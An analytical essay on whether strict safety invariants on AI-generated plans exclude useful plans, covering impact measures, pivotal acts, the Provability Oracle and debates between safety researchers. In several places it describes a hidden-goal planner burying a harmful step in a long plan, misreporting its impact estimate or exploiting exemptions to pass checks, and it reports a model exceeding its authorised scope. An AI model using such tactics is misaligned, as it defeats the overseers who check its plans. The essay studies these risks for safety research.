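# Whether strict safety invariants leave room for useful AI plans

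## Safety invariants on AI plans and the argument that they exclude useful ones

A safety invariant on an AI plan is a condition that the plan must meet at every step and that an overseer can check without understanding why the plan works. Two examples are "Spend no more than ten thousand pounds" and "Do nothing that we could not undo within a week." Such conditions interest AI safety researchers because AI systems may come to produce plans that people cannot fully evaluate, and some of those systems may have aims that nobody intended. One objection is that the most useful plans are big, and a condition strict enough to stop a dangerous AI would probably stop them too.

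### Planning, checking and carrying out

In the arrangement considered here, one AI system proposes plans, other systems or people check them, and people decide which plans go ahead. Eric Drexler described a version of this called "open agency". Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. A varied set of critics compares the rest and helps choose among them. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules, budgets and continued monitoring. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may stay inside it where no one can read them. In an open agency, the plan has to leave the planner in some readable form, if only because other systems must act on it. However, any of the roles could go to a model far more capable than the people in charge.

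Checkers may be able to read a plan without being able to judge it. If a planner that knows more molecular biology than any person alive submits four hundred pages on a new treatment, the checkers may follow every instruction and still not know whether the treatment will cure anybody. Part of the difficulty is what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named "scalable oversight", the problem of respecting an objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but cannot ask the staff about every object it finds. Plans are even harder to evaluate, because the only complete test of a plan is to carry it out.

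The checkers may also know less than the planner. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of research on AI that changes the world as little as possible, point out that an AI may know of long-term effects that its overseers do not foresee. People could then believe that a system was still within its safe range after it had left. *Low impact*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), adds that a capable system will have more ways of acting than people can imagine and check.

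All of this would matter less if the planner were reliably on its overseers' side. The hard case is a hidden-goal planner, an AI that produces plans while pursuing aims its overseers do not know. Such a planner may submit excellent plans most of the time, but it may also submit one that reads like a vaccination drive and whose real purpose lies in a single step among hundreds. The more capable the planner, the less likely the checkers are to find that step.

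Checkers who cannot tell whether a plan will work may still be able to tell whether it meets certain necessary conditions, such as staying within budget. They can reject a plan that fails one of these conditions, but passing them all does not show that a plan is good. Invariants are necessary conditions that must hold at each step, not only at the end. They are necessary only because the overseers decide to reject any plan that violates them, so it remains to be seen whether any good plan can satisfy them.

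### Three invariants

The argument concerns three invariants. The first, reversibility, requires that after any step people could still return the world to roughly its earlier state. A lease that allows shelves but forbids knocking down walls sets a similar rule. *Low impact* describes a demanding version, the "abortable plan". For example, an AI that used self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink would give every machine a quiet self-destruct button, so that starting the job and then aborting it partway would change very little overall.

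A resource ceiling caps the money, material, energy or time a plan may use. For example, a parent sets one by giving a child only twenty pounds to spend at the fair. Limited reach confines a plan's effects to a certain area, or to certain people or things, as when a town tries a new bus timetable on a single route.

A plan's footprint combines how irreversible the plan is, how many resources it uses and how far its effects reach. *Low impact* uses the term in a retelling of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a well-designed agent fills the cauldron with a minimum footprint and without the legion of self-copying broomsticks.

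Much of the existing research concerns impact measures, which are rules that assign each plan or action a number for how much it changes the world. In several of the designs that Naiff and Goel review, the agent's score is its success at the task minus a penalty for impact, so a big enough success can outweigh a big impact. An invariant is a fixed limit that applies however well the agent does at the task. Overseers can turn any impact measure into an invariant by setting a maximum. They would like the invariant to be value-agnostic, meaning that a checker can apply it without knowing what people value, because such a condition leaves less to argue over and less for a clever planner to exploit.

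### Safety, liveness and the empty plan

Computer scientists encountered the weakness of such conditions in the 1970s. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided what a programmer has to prove into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. He used "invariant" to mean an assertion that stays true throughout the program's execution. In his first example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The buffer holds at most b messages, and the invariant is that the number inside, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. In outline, the proof shows that the program starts in an acceptable state and that no single step leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. It does not depend on what the messages are about or why they are sent.

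A safety invariant such as a spending ceiling appeals to someone checking the plans of a planner whose goal is hidden, because it can be enforced whatever the plan is for. Spending starts at zero, and the checker refuses any step that would take the total over the ceiling.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A set P is a safety property if every execution σ that lies outside P has gone wrong for good by some identifiable point:

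if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. The bad thing happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards repairs it. P is a liveness property if every finite opening α has at least one continuation β with αβ ∈ P. For a liveness property it is never too late.

Alpern and Schneider conclude that a safety property can never require something to happen eventually. Lamport gives the standard illustration in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online tutorial. Mutual exclusion is the rule that only one process at a time may run certain stretches of code, called critical sections. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section obeys this rule. The empty plan likewise satisfies the three invariants, because it leaves nothing to undo, spends nothing and affects nobody.

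The empty plan satisfies the three invariants because each of them limits the change that a plan makes, and a plan without steps makes none. Doing nothing does not satisfy every safety property, however. Alpern and Schneider mention the property that a variable x differs in any two successive states. This is a safety property under their definition, and a program that does nothing would violate it.

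A requirement with a deadline can also be a safety property. As Lamport notes in the tutorial, the claim that something happens within a billion years is a safety property because a finite record is enough to refute it. "The bridge is open by 2030" is therefore a safety property too, and the empty plan fails it. Overseers could add such a requirement to their list, but to check it in advance they would have to predict whether the plan will succeed, which is the judgment they could not make.

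Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A full specification of a good plan would likewise have two parts, the invariants and the requirement that the benefit arrives. Call the size of benefit below which a plan does not matter the usefulness threshold. The plans that pass the invariants and also reach this threshold are the room that the invariants leave. The author of a comment on *Low impact* wished for something like this: a simple, trainable concept of everything an AI should not do "which left enough space to include pivotal acts". (A pivotal act is a single beneficial act large enough to change decisively humanity's prospects of surviving advanced AI.)

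The theorem does not guarantee that safety invariants leave any room for useful plans. "No process ever enters its critical section" is a safety property and "some process eventually enters" is a liveness property. Each is easy to satisfy alone, but no execution satisfies both. Still, programmers routinely combine safety with liveness. Peterson's algorithm, one of the exercises in Lamport's tutorial, keeps two processes from being in their critical sections at the same time and still eventually admits each process that tries to enter. Logic alone therefore doesn't determine how many useful plans the invariants allow, and an argument that they allow none needs premises about the world.

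### The objection in premises

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) raised an early version of this worry in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, remarking that low impact "seems to preclude any action of significance". They considered an AI with an adjustable penalty on its impact, and doubted that there is always a safe setting between one where the AI does nothing and one where it does something dangerous. They did not think this settled the matter, and proposed ways to allow particular large effects. Drexler is less worried. He lists time and budget constraints among the advantages of open agencies, and thinks such agencies are best suited to large tasks such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug.

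Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Plans that matter bring large benefits.
2. Large benefits need a large footprint.
3. Invariants that bind a hidden-goal planner must exclude every plan with a large footprint.

Therefore no plan that matters passes the invariants.

Malaria control is a natural test case for the premises. A plan to eliminate the disease from a whole region could save a great many lives, and it would probably be expensive, affect everyone living there and make some irreversible changes.

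The argument is valid if "large" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. The first two premises imply that every plan that reaches the usefulness threshold has a large footprint, and the third implies that no plan with a large footprint passes the invariants, so no useful plan passes. But if useful plans began at a footprint of 50 on some scale, and the invariants only needed to forbid footprints above 80, useful plans between 50 and 80 would not be ruled out.

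Premise 2 is easier to defend than it may look, because a plan fails as soon as it breaches one invariant. The premise requires only that every useful plan be irreversible, expensive or far-reaching, not all three. But because it covers every useful plan, a single plan that was cheap, local, reversible and hugely beneficial would refute it.

Premise 3 needs the most explaining, because it applies the limit to every large plan when only some of them are bad. *Low impact* gives an example. If an AI cures cancer, one further consequence is that people notice they are well. If the cure replicates and consumes the biosphere, that is a further consequence too. Overseers who exempt the consequences of success from the limit allow both, and overseers who exempt nothing block both. The two cases differ in that people would welcome one and dread the other, which a value-agnostic condition by definition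 ignores. A hidden-goal planner could therefore use any exemption made for large good plans to get a large bad one approved.

A commenter on *Towards a new impact measure*, a post proposing one such measure, thinks the difficulty is more general: it is hard to achieve together objectivity (no dependence on human values), safety (no catastrophic plan gets through) and non-triviality (the AI can still do something useful). The commenter also notes that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet all but one of the criteria that researchers had drawn up for a good impact measure. If the reward for a task is at most 1, an agent that incurs this penalty for any action would do best to do nothing.

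Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, took a similar view on the podcast AXRP (2021). She credited Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, with the point that an impact measure cannot be both value-agnostic and useful, and said she pretty much agreed. These are expert judgments, and neither comes with a proof. They also apply only to value-agnostic conditions. Overseers could avoid this form of the difficulty by building some knowledge of human values into their invariants, but they would then have to get those values right.

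Premise 1 is partly a definition, since its strength depends on where the usefulness threshold lies. Premise 2 is hard to believe if the threshold is low enough that a slightly better bus timetable counts as a plan that matters, but it is close to certain if only pivotal acts count. *Low impact* acknowledges that such an act would have a vast impact in one sense, even if the AI performing it was built to minimize its impact.

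## How large a benefit must be to matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets one of the highest thresholds for usefulness. He thinks a plan for advanced AI matters only if it stops other people's AI from killing everyone. Other writers would accept a cure for cancer, or many small reductions in risk, as enough. The objection that strict safety invariants leave too little room for useful plans is much weaker under their thresholds than under his.

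### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's threshold for a benefit large enough to matter is the pivotal act, which he defined in 2015 on the wiki Arbital as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says that its author started hearing the term only in 2020 and thinks most people picked it up from context without reading the Arbital page.

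Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" also covered disasters. An AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event, and so did anything that kept people from building such an AI. The person who revised the definition, with Yudkowsky's agreement, thought that destroying the world was drastically easier than saving it, so a question such as "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" had two very different answers. Pivotal acts are now good by definition, and the bad events are called existential catastrophes. In conversation, people often use "pivotal act" more narrowly to mean an act that ends the period in which somebody could suddenly kill everyone with advanced AI or a biological weapon.

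Yudkowsky deliberately made the definition hard to satisfy. He worried that people would stretch it to cover research they already wanted to do, by arguing that it helps something that helps something else. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is not, even though it is highly desirable.

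His list of things that are not pivotal includes curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Eliminating malaria from a region presumably wouldn't be pivotal either. It would be pivotal for an AI to copy the minds of fifty researchers into computers and run them ten thousand times faster than normal. Each copy could then do ten thousand years' work on making AI safe in one year.

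If a plan must be at least as large as a pivotal act to matter, then premise 1, which says that plans that matter have large benefits, is true by definition.

Yudkowsky sets the threshold this high because he expects dangerous AI to spread. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to as well. A developer that builds only weak, safe systems does nothing about those five. So, in his view, one developer must use such AI for a single very large act while few others have it. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but chose it as an example that would need slightly more power than the real act.

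He also denies that any act could be both pivotal and weak enough to be safe. If such an act existed, people could already carry it out without AI. He argues that they can't because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they would need an AI that could do things they could not work out for themselves. This argument is persuasive for acts that need a new idea, but less so for acts that people already understand and find too slow or too expensive, since an AI might make those faster or cheaper without producing a plan that nobody can follow.

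Yudkowsky says he would take a system that performed a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people, because he thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone on the present course. Someone who accepts this threshold has little reason to insist on strict invariants.

### The Provability Oracle

The Provability Oracle is an imaginary AI that is about as close to the empty plan as a working system can get. In the version in Arbital's *Relevant limited AI*, people give a theorem to the oracle, which is sealed in a shielded box and writes a proof in a formal language. A simple program checks the proof, prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and throws the proof away without anyone reading it. The oracle doesn't have the checker's exact code.

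Suppose people submit k theorems and get back k digits, each a 0 or a 1. If the checker has no flaw, it prints 1 only when it receives a valid proof, so even an oracle with hidden goals cannot make a false theorem look true. The oracle can still give the checker nonsense for a theorem it could have proved. People then see a 0, which means only that the checker received no valid proof. The oracle can therefore influence the world only by choosing which provable theorems to leave unproved.

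Yudkowsky thinks the oracle may be safe because it may have no kinds of action open to it that its builders don't know about. But he sees no use for it that would get humanity out of danger. Nobody has proposed a plan that would save the world if only people could find out which theorems follow from the standard axioms of set theory.

Yudkowsky argues that even if the oracle advanced mathematics in a way that helped with alignment, it would be one of a great many contributions to mathematical progress, and AI developers would carry on much as before. He allows that a reader may still think of a spectacularly clever use for it, in which case MIRI would make such oracles a research priority.

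Another suggestion is that humanity should build only Provability Oracles. Every developer in the world would then have to refrain indefinitely from building any other kind of AI. According to Arbital, this fails because humanity cannot coordinate well enough to make and keep such an agreement, and because the oracle gives nobody a way to prevent other kinds of AI from being built. If humanity could coordinate that well, the agreement itself would provide most of the safety, and the oracle would add little.

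Yudkowsky therefore left it as an open problem to find a task that makes great progress against the larger danger and that a limited AI can do. He listed three ways in which a task might qualify:

- Its goal is exceptionally easy to specify, so that an AI could pursue it safely if researchers had a reliable method for keeping its impact low.
- An AI that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself could carry it out.
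- It leaves the AI so few options that people can contain it, while one of those options is still a trustworthy solution that people could not have found alone.

The oracle has few enough options, but none of them is such a solution. A mathematician who wanted to know whether a conjecture was provable would still value it highly, so a system can satisfy very strict conditions and do real work. Whether this refutes the objection depends on what counts as useful.

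### Many modest contributions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks no single act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism, he argues that aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in ordinary ways. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and take up opportunities that such an AI could otherwise have used to grow. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something about it from experiments and failures before then.

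Small reductions in risk can add up. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and each of thirty plans removes 2 per cent of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce the risk to 20 × 0.98³⁰, or about 11 per cent, though none of them would be pivotal on Yudkowsky's definition. If plans like these matter, premise 1 is false for each of them, and the objection no longer shows that they need a large footprint.

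Benefits take time to add up, and critics doubt there will be enough time. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces much of the dispute to how fast AI will improve. Christiano expects gradual progress in which many actors adopt each advance before the next one arrives. He has modelled this progress with the equation ẋ = x², where x is the level of capability and ẋ is how fast it grows. The solution is a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but goes to infinity at a finite date.

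The reviewer suggests that AI built specifically to improve itself might follow a steeper hyperbola, which starts below the ordinary one and then overtakes it. If the ordinary curve is ẋ = ax², the steeper one is ẋ = cx², and they cross at level x, then the time left before the explosion drops at that moment from 1/(ax) to 1/(cx). With c ten times as large as a, ten remaining years become one, and thirty modest plans may have no time to take effect. The reviewer offers this as a way of thinking about the problem and does not fit the curves to data, so the argument shows that a sudden acceleration is compatible with smooth progress beforehand, but not that one is likely.

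The same reviewer shares some of Christiano's dislike of the pivotal act and prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which leaves open what form the defence will take. Such a system would still need aligned AI capable enough to run it, so the threshold falls less than the milder name suggests.

### Planning for a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that intending to carry out a pivotal act harms the people who intend it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he imagines an organisation that plans to use artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to shut down every other AGI project by force, perhaps through hacking, sabotage or threats. The organisation has to hire people who can tolerate its hostility towards the rest of the world. Outsiders will not want to work with it, and as it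 grows its own staff will start to distrust each other. Once the organisation has a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it before competitors can react. Other developers, afraid for their property and perhaps for their safety, will race harder.

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them probably will. These are the usual premises for such a plan, but he denies that they mean the first developer should destroy its rivals' hardware. He says that well before that point, the developer could show what its systems can do to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

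Some commenters thought that he had misjudged his opponents. One wrote that people favour pivotal acts because they doubt that evidence will persuade global institutions to act, not because they have made a logical mistake. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", the commenter added. Telling people that the matter is the United Nations' job does not help them much if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care.

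In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch distinguishes a pivotal outcome from the act that might bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This outcome would come from a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system on the world, and from a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He admits that the process would require solving a great many coordination problems, and does not predict that humanity will succeed.

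The invariants would then apply to each part of the immune system separately. Premise 1 is true of the whole system but false of most of its parts. For example, a plan to secure one country's power stations could have a small footprint and still count as a contribution. But overseers would need to track the total footprint, because limits on each part do not by themselves limit the whole.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked what "way more secure" means, who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, and Critch had set the details aside to discuss how such an outcome might come about.

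Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, distinguished two meanings of "safer" that apply to invariants generally. A precaution can be less likely to cause a bad outcome itself, or it can make a bad outcome less likely overall. He says the FDA's ban on tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. An invariant that blocks a good plan may likewise make the planner less likely to cause harm but leave the world worse off.

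Bensinger estimates that if humanity gets through, there is roughly a 2 to 5 per cent chance that it does so by a pivotal process. A commenter who disagrees with him at length gives planned pivotal acts the same 2 to 5 per cent. Both estimates are guesses, and the match between them mostly shows how much informed people disagree about where the threshold should be.

### The Goldilocks Zone

Proponents of Bounded AI try to get very large benefits from systems that could not cause a catastrophe. They picture each ability an AI might have as a dimension in a space, so that each system is a point. One boundary in this space marks the combinations of abilities that would let a system pursue its aims without limit and without anyone being able to stop it. Another marks the combinations that could deliver a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence. Their Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities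 Conjecture is that a region between the two boundaries contains systems that can safely provide the key benefits of superintelligence.

A system in the zone would be very good at some things and poor at others. The proponents' existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It may remove bottlenecks in biological research, and they see no prospect of it causing an existential catastrophe on its own. They also want people to be able to interrupt any system whose limits are uncertain. Writing in early 2025, they were somewhat encouraged by the unevenness of language models, which could answer doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. They acknowledge that this unevenness may not last, and that developers might then have to create it deliberately.

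The conjecture is about what a system can do, while an invariant limits what a plan does. A narrow AI that could never take over anything might still design a drug that a billion people take. So even if the conjecture is true, the best plans from such systems might not pass a strict limit on reach.

Yudkowsky doubts that abilities separate so neatly. He says one cannot build a system that can drive only red cars, because whatever it learns will work for blue ones too. The proponents partly concede this. They call a field "high-risk" when the abilities that bring great benefits in it are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and medical research is one of their examples. This is awkward for the conjecture, since many people hope for the largest benefits from medicine.

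A reader of the proposal argued that the benefit must be even larger, because others would still build unbounded systems even if some people got great value from bounded ones. The reader thought bounded AI should therefore aim at a pivotal act. A defender answered that the kinds of AI already in wide use affect how people judge the risks and benefits of building more, and that it might be possible, though not easy, to influence this. The defender's response to aiming for a pivotal act was "Something in this direction, yes."

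### Ordinary benefits and the cost of forgoing them

People who are ill now might find it strange that a cure for cancer is considered too small a benefit to matter. The journalist Kelsey Piper has described what the world gives up by developing AI slowly. About 150,000 people die every day, or roughly 55 million a year, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Five million families a year bury a child under five. AI that could do everything a biomedical researcher does might give the world the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top researchers, up from tens of thousands. Piper argues that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should expect a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

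Piper still wants AI development to slow down, because she thinks the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is too high. But by her reasoning, strict invariants also mean that some people die who could have been saved. That number could be very large if the invariants ruled out such a cure, and small if they only delayed it by a few weeks of checking.

Readers questioned whether more research would bring the benefits so quickly. One pointed out that scientists designed the COVID-19 vaccine in very little time, but trials, manufacture and distribution took far longer. Someone replied that abundant AI labour could also plan the factories and transport, and that a cure delayed by years would still arrive long before 2200. Another reader noted that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases, but people who can't pay for them go without. This suggests that some valuable plans would focus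 on getting existing medicines to patients.

Ordinary benefits like these weaken premise 1 because they can be split among many small plans. A plan that saves a hundred lives in one district is tiny beside a pivotal act, but ten thousand such plans save a million lives. Overseers could check each plan against the same limits on spending and reach, and stop the programme if early districts went badly. A cure for cancer is harder to split, since the discovery may come from one large project.

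Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect most benefits of AI to arrive piecemeal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing a method, developing products from it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. They argue that the later stages take decades. The effect of electric dynamos did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained their workers.

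The need for safety further slows the development and use of AI where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because it was unsafe to let them learn by crashing.

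If they are right, institutions already impose something like a limited-reach condition, and invariants that restrict each plan to a small trial may sacrifice little additional benefit. Their evidence is best for technologies that people have to learn to use. It is weaker for an AI that could reorganise the factory itself, and they deliberately set aside superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Some of their figures are also dated. The survey they cite, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours, is from August 2024.

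### When rivals set the threshold

Suppose a planner under strict invariants offers a customer a benefit b, and a rival without them offers a larger benefit B. If the customer will give up at most s for safety, the first planner keeps the customer only if b is at least B − s. If B is 100 and s is 20, the planner must offer at least 80, so an offer of 70 loses the customer even though it may do a great deal of good. If B then rises to 150 and s stays the same, the planner must offer at least 130, even if people's needs haven't changed.

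How large a benefit must be also depends on rivals when the danger comes from the rivals' own AI, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Bensinger expects developers who care about safety to be at a major speed disadvantage, and is reluctant to add any step that is not crucial for alignment. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* argues that any realistic solution to alignment may make a system less capable, and that the larger this penalty is, the more people must rely on governments and general good sense to stop unaligned AI from coming first.

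In 2026 two companies responded to this pressure differently. In February Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

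OpenAI held back one product release to stay within an authorised scope, which is close to the condition that this report calls limited reach. Anthropic's case is different because it changed a standing rule about development, where a long pause could make a company lose its place among the leaders. A company may well accept a late product to keep a strict limit, but abandon the limit if keeping it means falling behind for good.

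Rivals who all accept the same limit no longer push each other's thresholds up. MIRI noted that by October 2026, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees were calling for a possible industry-wide slowdown. MIRI now goes further, and *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes MIRI's work since 2024 as informing policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. Yudkowsky, commenting on the review of Christiano's post, summed up his advice as "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop and make themselves more intelligent before they go on.

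An effective halt would do what the pivotal act was supposed to do, without a plan from an AI. The remaining AI systems could then be useful just by helping to cure diseases or run clinics. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having less of one means needing more of the other. If people can agree on less, they need more from their AI, so the usefulness threshold rises.

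| Usefulness threshold | Who proposes or applies it | What follows for premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A single act that decisively improves humanity's prospects | Yudkowsky | True by definition; even a cure for cancer falls short |
| A defence against unaligned AI, in whatever form | *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* | True of the defence as a whole |
| A pivotal outcome that many institutions bring about | Critch | True of the outcome, false of most contributions to it |
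| Any real reduction in risk | Christiano | False of many plans that matter |
| A significant part of the benefits of superintelligence | Proponents of Bounded AI | True of the total; single plans may be smaller |
| Lives saved and poverty relieved | Piper | True of a cure for cancer, false of small plans that add up |
| Gains that spread through institutions over decades | Narayanan and Kapoor | False of most single plans, true of their sum |
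| Enough benefit to keep up with less careful rivals | Developers under competition | Becomes true as rivals offer more; a shared limit can reverse this |

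## What counts as irreversible or far-reaching, and why a total ban forbids everything

A literal ban on irreversible or distant effects forbids making breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that cooks for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins instead of Bob. Nobody can undo the breakfast's effect on the election once the votes are in, and that effect extends to everyone Alice will govern.

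Every act has irreversible effects, because it puts some particles in different places, the differences spread, and nobody can put all the particles back. Doing nothing has permanent consequences too, so even the empty plan breaks a total ban on irreversible effects. It passes only if overseers measure plans against the inaction baseline, the world as it would have been had the AI done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

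Any plan other than the empty one still fails when measured from that baseline. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider someone who drives to the supermarket for milk. The car slightly delays other drivers, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born, who then delays other drivers. They estimate that an action that alters 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed a conception. A single drive may alter fewer days than that, but it still creates a significant risk of changing one.

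The reversibility invariant is weaker than a literal ban, since it requires only a return to roughly the earlier state. Naiff and Goel describe a way to measure how hard that return is. If returning to the baseline state takes N steps, the plan scores 1 − γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Let γ be 0.99 and let each step take a day. Taking down shelves that need a week to put back scores about 0.07, demolishing a building that needs 200 days to rebuild scores about 0.87, and losing something forever scores 1. Unfortunately, the death of one mouse and the extinction of all mice both score 1. A refined version, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach and averages the results, so an act that puts more states out of reach scores higher.

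Both scores depend on what the AI can reach. A planner with a hidden goal might know how to reverse a change that nobody else could, so overseers would have to count a change as reversible only if people could undo it without the planner's help.

### Describing the world coarsely

Armstrong and Levinstein separate the breakfast from a coup by describing the world with a long list of variables and treating two worlds as the same if every variable matches. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, but the list leaves out the positions of individual atoms. They want millions or even billions of variables, varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

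The penalty R is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any description:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is the list of values in world w, X means that the AI is on, and ¬X means that it is off.

Suppose the list contains only who wins the election and whether malaria deaths in a region halve. With the AI off, Alice has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, independently, deaths have a 20 per cent chance of halving. An AI that makes breakfast without knowing how the voter will react leaves both chances unchanged. An AI that rigs the election raises Alice's chance to 95 per cent, and one that runs a good malaria campaign raises the chance of halving deaths to 95 per cent.

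| Description of the world | AI off | Breakfast | Rigged election | Malaria campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins, deaths halve | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.475 |
| Alice wins, deaths do not halve | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.025 |
| Bob wins, deaths halve | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.475 |
| Bob wins, deaths do not halve | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| R | | 0 | 0.36 | 0.375 |

The breakfast scores 0 even though it may decide the election, because the AI could not have predicted which way. A limit on R therefore doesn't forbid everything. But the malaria campaign scores slightly more than the rigged election, so any limit that rules out the rigging also rules out the campaign. Overseers could allow the campaign by taking malaria off the list, but then a plan to spread malaria would also score 0.

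The choice of variables also matters. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that finds it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the variables mostly record where large masses are, killing every human would count as a trivial change by comparison. The people who choose the variables therefore need some idea of what matters to people, but not an exact definition. They also need to catch the AI early, because one that already controlled the world could set the variables to any values.

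Adding variables can also weaken the formula. If the list gains ten coin tosses that the AI does not affect, each description splits into 1,024 equally likely ones, and R for the rigged election falls from 0.36 to about 0.00035. Adding up all the differences and halving the total avoids this problem. The rigged election then scores 0.45 and the malaria campaign 0.75, however many unrelated variables the list includes.

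Deciding whose predictions to use is harder. If the AI knows that apricots will win Alice the election, the same breakfast has a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI make its own best estimate of R, which is reasonable if the AI is actually trying to keep R low. But a planner with a hidden goal could report a low R for a plan it knew would change a great deal. If overseers used their own predictions instead, the planner could choose effects they would not foresee.

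### The Paralysis Argument

Moral rules against causing harm lead to a similar difficulty. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that non-consequentialists, who think that more than outcomes determines what is right, must try to do as little as possible if they hold the usual views about harm. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it as a reason to doubt those views. Southan, in *Summary*, sets out their argument in six premises, which are roughly these:

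1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. Doing harm is more wrong than bringing about an equal benefit is right.
3. Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing one.
4. The indirect, long-run effects of an action matter far more than its direct ones.
5. Nobody has reason to think that the indirect effects of everyday actions do much more good than harm.
6. People who stay still merely allow the future to happen.

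MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the asymmetry with a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar, a low roll saves a life, and any other roll kills somebody. If both results are equally likely and a death one causes counts twice as much as a life one saves, the expected value of a roll is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2, or minus half a life, which a dollar does not make up for. Driving to the supermarket is like rolling such dice repeatedly for centuries. A thousand rolls have an expected value of minus 500 lives, while someone who stays at home only allows deaths and rescues, which balance out. Even saving a child doesn't help, because the rescuer becomes responsible for everything the child and its descendants do.

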